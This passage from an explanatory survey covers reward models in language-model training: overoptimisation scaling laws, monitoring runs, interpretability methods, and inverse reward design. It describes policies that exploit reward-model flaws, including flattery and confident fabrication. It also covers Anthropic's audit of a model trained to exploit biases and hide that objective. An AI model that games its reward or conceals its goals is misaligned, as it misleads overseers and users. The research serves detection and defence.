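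Ties caused part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both responses in two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and he warns that the gains did not always carry over to the harder task. A reward model that outputs a precise number will rarely produce ties, but it can still be better at rating prompts than at ranking responses to the same prompt. Benchmarks such as RewardBench avoid the mistake by comparing responses to the same prompt. A developer who uses a correlation should subtract each prompt's average first.

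### Optimising until quality falls

Optimising against a reward model tests it on the responses that the optimisation favours, but this requires measuring the target quality of those responses at many stages of optimisation. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

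The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. With the gain set to zero at the start,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The β here is a coefficient fitted to the measurements and has nothing to do with the KL penalty, also written β. The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. Each method has its own values.

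Take invented values for best-of-N, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where it is 1.25, and it is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so these distances translate into numbers of samples:

| Samples per prompt | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |
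| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Sixteen samples bring 79% of the largest possible gain, and reaching the peak would take 200 billion, far more than anyone will draw. With values like these, it is hard to over-optimise by accident using best-of-N. With a weaker reward model, the gain would peak lower and after fewer samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions with 60,000.

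Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise or lower the gold score by the same amount, so it may still be improving the policy at a KL divergence where best-of-N has passed its peak. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy's score. The compute needed to draw more samples limits best-of-N, but reinforcement learning has no comparable natural limit because every additional training step moves the policy further.

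Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Each extra point of proxy score then comes with an extra half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

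Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

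Changing the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The curves are limited evidence because the gold score came from a model rather than a person. The gold model belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may have shared mistakes, and a shared mistake does not lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues also point out that their set-up leaves out cases where people's labels differ from what those people actually want. For both reasons, target quality could peak earlier than the gold score.

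### What later work confirmed and revised

Training the policy directly on comparisons, as in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

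Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The tighter of the two limits applies, so moving the policy further helps only while $K$ is smaller than about $\log M$. After that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks following the reward model's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. Returns to more data diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%, and doubling it from its value at 10,000 would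 take 10,000 trillion comparisons.

The proof assumes, for simplicity, that each response has an independent random quality, so a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. Real reward models, by contrast, are useful because they generalise. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to four billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities. The formula gives only the shape of the curve, so a developer who wants a numerical limit for $K$ still has to measure where quality peaks for their own reward model.

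Later work has also found that larger reward models help. Raychev and colleagues found that, for judges that answered without reasoning first, quality kept improving as the judge grew beyond the size of the policy. They also found that a half-trained reasoning judge could train a better policy than the finished judge, even though the finished judge was more accurate on held-out pairs. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well. The newer results are a reason not to rely on that, although they concern a different kind of reward model.

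It is well established across methods and model sizes that measured quality rises and then falls with more optimisation. But all of these studies used a language model or reward model in place of human judges, so it is much less certain where quality would peak if people judged it.

### Watching a training run

During training, the reward model's score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the reward model, so developers need at least one measurement that the policy is not being trained to increase. A common choice is a held-out judge, a second reward model or language model that scores the policy's responses but does not influence training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward model. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's rating from a large judge model reached 803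 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, so a developer who kept only the final version would have lost much of the improvement.

A held-out judge cannot detect flaws it shares with the reward model. If both overrate invented quotations, both scores will rise as the policy produces more of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot distinguish a shared error from real quality, so comparing the scores more carefully does not help. A judge from another company may have learned from similar data and may favour similar responses. Where possible, developers should include a different kind of check, such as running the policy's code against hidden tests.

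KL divergence takes little compute to track and needs no judge. For a fixed method and reward model, it is closely related to the gold score, so a developer who has found the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks in one run can use it as a limit in similar runs. But it measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A policy can change a lot in style without any change in quality, or do harm with a small, targeted change. In the earlier example with one worthless response in a million, a policy at a KL divergence of 5, below the 6.25 at which the invented best-of-N curve peaked, could already write that response 41% of the time.

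Response length is worth plotting because reward models often overrate long responses. Gao and colleagues mention policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a reward model with seven billion parameters raised scores by making responses longer, whereas length stayed much more stable with a reward model of 72 billion. Longer answers can be better, so an increase in length doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to read some of the answers. Stable length is even weaker evidence that there is no fault. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods added a correction for length to the training objective and found that it did not cure overoptimisation and might have made it worse. A policy can also become more confident, more flattering or better at defending wrong answers without its answers getting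 longer.

Of these signs, only fresh human judgements measure what people think of the policy's current responses. Developers can also use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, but they did not test this. Human judgements miss whatever people overlook, so a developer who tracked only human approval would have counted the runs by Wen and colleagues as successes.

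Cost limits how often developers can check a policy against human judgment. If people make 400 comparisons between the current policy's responses and the starting model's, the measured win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Repeating this every 50 steps of a 1,000-step run takes 8,000 comparisons, or 133 hours at a minute each. A developer could save money by scheduling human checks less often, monitoring the held-out judge, KL divergence and length continuously, and adding a human check when one of them changes sharply. A flaw that changes none of these measures sharply would go unnoticed until the next scheduled check.

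Measured human win rates are noisy, so stopping at the first drop would end many good runs by chance. It is safer to save the policy at each check, continue for a while and go back to the version with the highest win rate. But choosing the highest of 20 noisy results favours versions whose scores were raised by chance. If all 20 versions were equally good, the apparent best would look nearly five points better than it is. Developers should therefore judge the chosen version again on new comparisons, with prompts that weren't used to choose it.

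## Finding out what a reward model rewards

Held-out comparisons and training runs can show that a reward model is faulty without showing which features of a response it overrates. OpenAI had to identify such a feature after ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Mentions of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" style setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the cause was one of OpenAI's reward signals, which scored answers that mentioned such creatures above otherwise similar answers that did not. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested that model noticed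 the goblins immediately, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

Most methods for explaining a reward model involve changing something about a response and measuring how far the score moves. Choosing what to change is difficult because the model may reward something few people would think to test, such as mentions of goblins.

### Changing the input and watching the score

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made an early attempt with simple games. They trained networks to reproduce each game's known reward, without human preferences, and then drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that affect the output. One method computes the gradient, the rate at which the predicted reward changes as each pixel gets brighter. The other blurs one region of the image at a time and records the change in the predicted reward.

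In one game, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each move. The game's code checks whether the agent now covers a square where a goal was visible before the move, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network gave nearly 1. When the board had two goals and the agent covered one, it gave nearly 0. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied most on the score display at the edge of the screen.

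These faults did surprisingly little damage. A policy trained with the shortcut network was almost as good as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. In Seaquest, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 712 points with the display visible and 540 with it hidden. Policies trained on the true reward scored 1,746 and 934. Hiding the display, the network's main cue, made its predictions much noisier but did not widen its relative disadvantage.

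Saliency maps cannot distinguish harmful faults from harmless ones because they treat every change in the output alike. In these games, multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes every number but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the best policy even though the numbers hardly change. With a KL penalty, the scale of the scores also affects which policy is best, but a map still does not show what a policy trained on those scores would do. Michaud and colleagues also warned that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to.

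Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o edit the responses, because blurring does not work for text and deleting random words produces sentences that no policy would write. Their method starts with a prompt and two responses that the reward model has scored. For each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words and rewrites each response around them, making the higher-scoring one worse and the lower-scoring one better.

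The reward model then scores the edited responses. An edit is called a counterfactual if it reverses the original order of the two responses and a semifactual if it doesn't. In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the better response vague lowered its score but kept it ahead of the other response, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. The share of comparisons that reverse when an attribute is edited shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

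Jiang and colleagues checked the method on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, only one of which was trained on a dataset of comparisons about harmful content. On that dataset, edits that made a response more harmful or less sensitive reversed this model's preferences most often. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other.

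The edits also revealed faults that the original scores did not show. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model trained on harmlessness data correctly scored a refusal above an answer. But rewriting the refusal in disrespectful language or adding false information raised its score. Two reward models with eight billion parameters also scored disrespectful edits higher. In another case, two reward models scored a response that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner above one that tried to identify the owner, so an accuracy test would count both models as correct. Changing the tone of the better response was enough to reverse one model's ranking. The other model's ranking reversed only when the edit made the response less sensitive or less informative.

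A reversal rate depends on the gap between the original scores as well as on the model's sensitivity to the edit. An edit that lowers the higher score by 1 reverses a pair that is 0.5 apart but not one that is 2 apart. Edits may also change more than the intended attribute; for example, a ruder answer is often shorter. A fixed list of attributes covers only the faults that someone thought to include, and none of these 15 would have led a developer to check for goblins.

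### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are short enough, researchers can test all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of text in a language model's vocabulary, and each model's vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and all ranked highly on RewardBench.

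Even two reward models from the same developer produced very different lists. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the other put "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery" there. The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both placed some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear unusually often in the harmful responses that annotators reject, so training lowers the scores of the words themselves.

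Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For some models, this held even after Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, most clearly when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. A reward model's scores may partly reflect its original training as a language model. If so, the scores could push policies towards generic wording.

As an outside check, they compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, meaning they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. "Universe" came first among the users but averaged 320th among the reward models. "Black people" ranked around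 200th among the users and around 6,600th among the models, out of more than 7,000 items. A low correlation does not by itself show a fault in the models, because the website's users are not representative and saw pictures that the models did not. Those differences less easily explain why "Black people" ranked more than 6,000 places lower among the models.

Scoring every possible answer soon becomes impossible as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient, to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical and full of emoji. A policy under a KL penalty would rarely write such strings, and few real prompts call for a single word. The method is good at exposing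 differences between reward models, but it does not show which of these would survive training and affect a policy.

### Looking for features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a network that helps to interpret another network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers. It learns to express them as a combination of a few features from many thousands. Because only a few features are active on any piece of text, a person can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

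Researchers applied this to an open reward model with seven billion parameters. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on each of six layers and examined the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps. Removing the features one at a time and rescoring the responses would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate every feature's effect. They then removed each of the 300 features with the largest estimates to measure its effect directly.

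Some features appeared to respond to desirable qualities, such as correct grammar and staying on topic. Cruder features lowered the score for "I don't know" and web addresses, and raised it for thanks and admitting a mistake. The researchers then rewrote responses to test these interpretations. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer raised its score. They could also raise the score by including "You're right. I'm wrong." in the response.

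Removing the matching features usually cancelled only part of each effect. Other features may have contributed, or the rewriting may have changed something else, such as the punctuation. The experiment also didn't test a simpler method for comparison, in which a developer reads high-scoring responses, notices a recurring phrase and adds it to other responses to see whether their scores rise. Developers already find strong flaws this way, including a preference for long answers. Finally, the preference model was weak and was trained on inconsistent data, so what it rewarded is poor evidence of what newer models reward.

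### Describing a reward model with a rubric

All these methods produce fragments, such as a heat map, a list of words or a set of features. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to describe in plain English what a reward model rewards. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) that leads another language model, the judge, to the same preferences as the reward model.

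ARGO takes in prompts with two responses each, along with the reward model's probability that the first response is better. The judge reads the same responses and the rubric, reasons about them and produces its own probability. The search tries to bring the two probabilities together:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

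KL is the same measure of divergence as in the KL penalty, but here it compares the reward model's and the judge's predictions about one pair of responses. If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, the KL is 0 when the judge also gives it 80%, 0.19 when the judge gives it 50%, and 0.83 when the judge gives it 20%. The KL is much smaller when the judge reverses a close preference. It is 0.02 if the reward model is at 55% and the judge at 45%.

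A third language model writes the rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it in a loop of four steps:

1. The writer drafts a batch of rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric receives a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
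4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions to reflect what worked and what did not.

Early rubrics often had elaborate overrides, such as a cap on the overall grade for any response with an invented citation. Sodhi and colleagues found these easy to misapply. Later rubrics mostly dropped them, and agreement with the reward model rose. A rubric therefore depends partly on the judge, because a criterion the judge applies badly tends to disappear even if it describes the reward model correctly.

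#### What the rubrics contained

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. Both rubrics included accuracy and following instructions, but they differed on which criteria should take priority when they conflict.

The Population A rubric ranked relevance and concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and names, above accuracy. It described deliverables as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and it marked down answers that declined to guess. The Population B rubric favoured short, direct answers and marked down invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

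A policy trained on the first reward model could learn to give people exactly what they ask for, with errors that they notice only later. Each preference looks reasonable by itself, since most people would rather have a usable list with one error than a lecture on why the list is hard to write. But optimising for this tolerance of small errors could teach the policy to confidently make things up. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the difference between the rubrics is not due only to the people.

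The team also tried ARGO on a reward model for web pages. Human raters had compared pages by their appearance, and the resulting rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to usability and working features. In one pair, the reward model scored the page with the better layout higher even though that page had broken buttons. The rubric showed a gap in what the raters had judged, and Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward that checks whether a page works.

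#### What the unexplained quarter may hide

For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics fitted to people's original choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which leaves a clearer pattern for a rubric to capture. But elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they used that definition here, it explains part of the difference, because only the first set of rubrics was fitted to that model's labels.

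At 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model still disagree on about one pair in four. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubric gets roughly halfway from guessing to a perfect match. Many of the disagreements may be harmless near-ties, where the reward model's own probability is close to 50%. The agreement rate does not show how many, because it counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as one over a strong preference.

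The remaining pairs could also contain a rare flaw with a large effect. Suppose the reward model adds two points to any response that mentions a goblin, which is enough to decide almost any comparison. If the starting model mentions goblins in one of every 200 responses, about 1% of pairs will have a goblin in exactly one response. A judge that ignores goblins will still agree with the reward model on about half of those pairs by luck, so adding a line about goblins to the rubric would raise overall agreement by only about half a percentage point. In a test of 2,000 pairs, chance moves the agreement rate by about one point, so the search could easily miss the flaw. Training could still make goblins common, as it did with the invented quotations in the earlier example.

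Some patterns may also be hard to put into words, or may apply only to certain kinds of prompt. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse for a domain that mixes, for example, sales reports and legal documents. The lines that do appear in a rubric might not describe what the reward model responds to. If confident answers are usually longer, the scores from a rubric that rewards confidence can match those from a reward model that rewards length.

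Developers can test each line with the kind of edits Jiang and colleagues used. To test the line about minor inaccuracies, they could take 100 correct but cautious answers and write a version of each that contains a concrete list with one small error. If the reward model scores most of the flawed versions higher than the cautious answers, the line is probably right. Scoring the same lists without the error would show how much the error lowers the score.

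#### Editing the rubric

A developer who finds an unwanted line in a learned rubric could delete it. Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliably such edits would lead to better policies. They propose testing this by editing a rubric, training a policy against a judge that uses the edited version, and checking whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing.

Deleting the line changes the judge but not the reward model. To benefit from the edit, the developer would have to either use the judge as the training reward or collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. The first option would also change other rewards, because the judge orders about a quarter of pairs differently from the reward model. The unwanted preference may also remain in other criteria. Without the line about minor inaccuracies, the Population A rubric would still favour a confident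 tone and acceptance of the user's premise, which could be enough to reward many of the same answers.

OpenAI's response to the goblins does not settle the question. The company removed the entire reward signal rather than editing one criterion, retired the Nerdy setting, and filtered the training data. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of goblins.

### Auditing the policy instead

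A developer could also examine the policy itself for signs that it has learned to exploit a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could do this. They deliberately created a policy with a known fault and had four teams look for it.

They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and continued its training on synthetic documents, such as research abstracts, company memos and chat logs. The documents described 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. The team then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example responses and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47. They also trained Haiku not to reveal what it was doing.

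The policy exploited the other five biases as well, although it had never received a reward for doing so. It also exploited new biases that it encountered only in a news article in the prompt. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

The four teams knew nothing about this training. Their task was to explain an odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. The hours in the table run until a team discovered that the policy had learned about these biases:

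| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Only prompts and responses | More than 70 | Failed, with less than 15% of the behaviours identified |

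All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Team 1 gave the policy a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features led the team to the documents. Team 3 had access to the weights but did not use them. It wrote the opening words of the policy's reply, as if the policy were making a private note, and let the policy continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team terms to search for in the data.

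Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning would also have worked, without a sparse autoencoder. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query and a small separate language model to compare texts, one of the synthetic documents came up 20th. Sparse autoencoders still had an advantage with some other inputs. For example, a transcript in which the policy put chocolate in a recipe could lead to the relevant feature, whereas a search for similar texts usually failed. Access to the training data appears to have mattered more than any particular tool.

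Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods reliably. The task was unusually easy in one way, because the training data stated the biases outright, whereas a real bias may arise from thousands of comparisons without any document that describes it. It was harder than usual in another way, because the researchers had trained the policy to conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues list both as limitations.

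Examining the reward model is not enough to predict everything a policy will do. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised the five held-out biases, but the policy showed them anyway because of what it had learned about reward models in general. An auditor who understood the simulated reward model perfectly would have found the other 47 biases and failed to predict these five behaviours.

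Auditing only the policy has a different weakness, because the policy's responses depend on many things besides the reward model. Team 4 could not rule out that developers had trained each odd habit directly. A reward model will score any text an auditor gives it, and the methods of Jiang, Christian and Sodhi and their colleagues can start from those scores alone. The exception is Christian and colleagues' search for longer answers, which also needs gradients. Developers could therefore let outside auditors submit responses for scoring without releasing the weights or training data of either model.

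An auditor with both kinds of access could write the same response with and without an odd habit and compare the reward model's scores. A consistent difference would suggest that the reward model is the cause. Without one, as with the five held-out biases, the auditor would have to look elsewhere, starting with the policy's training data.

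## The case for keeping the reward uncertain

Even a careful audit leaves developers unsure how a reward model will score responses that nobody has tested. An agent that maximises expected reward ignores this uncertainty, even if developers record it, because it compares responses only by their expected scores. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one scores a response 10 while the other scores it −4. The expected score is 3, so the agent will treat this response exactly like one that both models score 3.

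Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call this well known. Replacing a distribution over reward functions with its average leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The KL penalty makes no difference, because it does not depend on the reward. If $\theta$ ranges over the plausible reward models and $\bar r$ is their average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

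A developer could average the models once, throw the individual ones away and end up with the same optimal policy.

The argument is valid, but it depends on three strong assumptions: that the average is correct, that people would accept any gamble with a good enough average, and that the agent cannot learn more about the reward before it acts.

### Choosing the highest score favours overestimates

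Even if a reward model's errors average out to zero, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses (best-of-16) will tend to select one whose score is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

A short derivation limits how large the effect can be. Let $e_1, \dots, e_K$ be the errors on $K$ responses, and assume that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda e_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every positive λ. Normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ satisfy this exactly. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, and the largest of $K$ positive numbers is never more than their sum, so

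$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k e_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k e_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\big] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k e_k] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$.

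For 16 responses the bound is about 2.4σ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the exact value for independent normal errors as about 1.8σ and warn that the square-root formula is a good approximation only when $K$ is large. The bound does not require independent errors, however, and it grows slowly, reaching only 3.3σ for 256 responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the chosen response falls short of the best available one by at most twice the bound.

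The response with the highest score need not have the largest error, because real quality also helps it win. If quality varies between responses with standard deviation $s$, and quality and errors are independent and normal, Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's average overstatement becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, about 1.77 for $K = 16$. With $s = \sigma = 1$, the winner scores about 2.5 points above the average response, and half of that lead is error.

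To correct for this, a developer can shrink each score towards the average by the factor $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. When every score is equally uncertain, shrinking leaves the order alone, so best-of-16 keeps the same response and the developer just expects less of it. When some scores are more uncertain than others, the order can change. Suppose quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Response A scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and response B scores 3 with a typical error of 2. The best estimates of their quality are

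$$\frac{2}{1+0.5^2} = 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{1+2^2} = 0.6$$

so A is the better choice. An agent that maximises expected reward needs only the numbers 1.6 and 0.6, just as the puzzle claims. But nobody can calculate them from the scores without knowing how uncertain each score is.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in a related setting. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis of selections made on 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over their rivals was 5 points too high on average, and shrinking the estimates brought it within 0.6 points of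 the held-out value. But rules that used such corrections to decide which versions to accept did no better over whole runs than accepting any version that scored higher.

The formula also requires an accurate σ. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts past outcomes almost perfectly but recommends a treatment with no benefit, because the treatment with the highest predicted benefit is the one the model is wrong about. A developer who measures σ on ordinary held-out responses could similarly miss large errors on the responses that a search selects. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already found, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

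### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes to a field of lava, which she never considered, and her reward function assigns lava an arbitrary value.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the robot should treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants and not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If $r$ is what Alice truly wants, the probability that she writes down the function $\tilde r$ is

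$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \;\propto\; \exp\big(c\;\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi) \mid \tilde r\,]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the robot's behaviour on the training maps when it follows $\tilde r$, and $c$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $r$ once the robot has seen $\tilde r$.

The training maps contain no lava, so a reward function with a penalty for lava produces the same behaviour on them as one without. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice, but it does learn about dirt and grass, because a different preference between them would have changed the route.

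Some invented numbers show what the robot can do with this. Reaching the target earns 20 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 6 steps, two of them over lava, and the detour takes 10 steps over dirt. Alice's function adds nothing for lava, so a robot that takes it literally expects 14 from the direct route and 10 from the detour. Now let the robot consider it equally likely that each lava square is worth −20, 0 or +20:

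| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −26 | 14 | 54 | 14 | −26 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the plausible reward functions still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point in their appendix, and their robot plans for the worst case instead. It samples plausible reward functions and looks for the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, which here is the detour.

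In tests on small grid maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot touched lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

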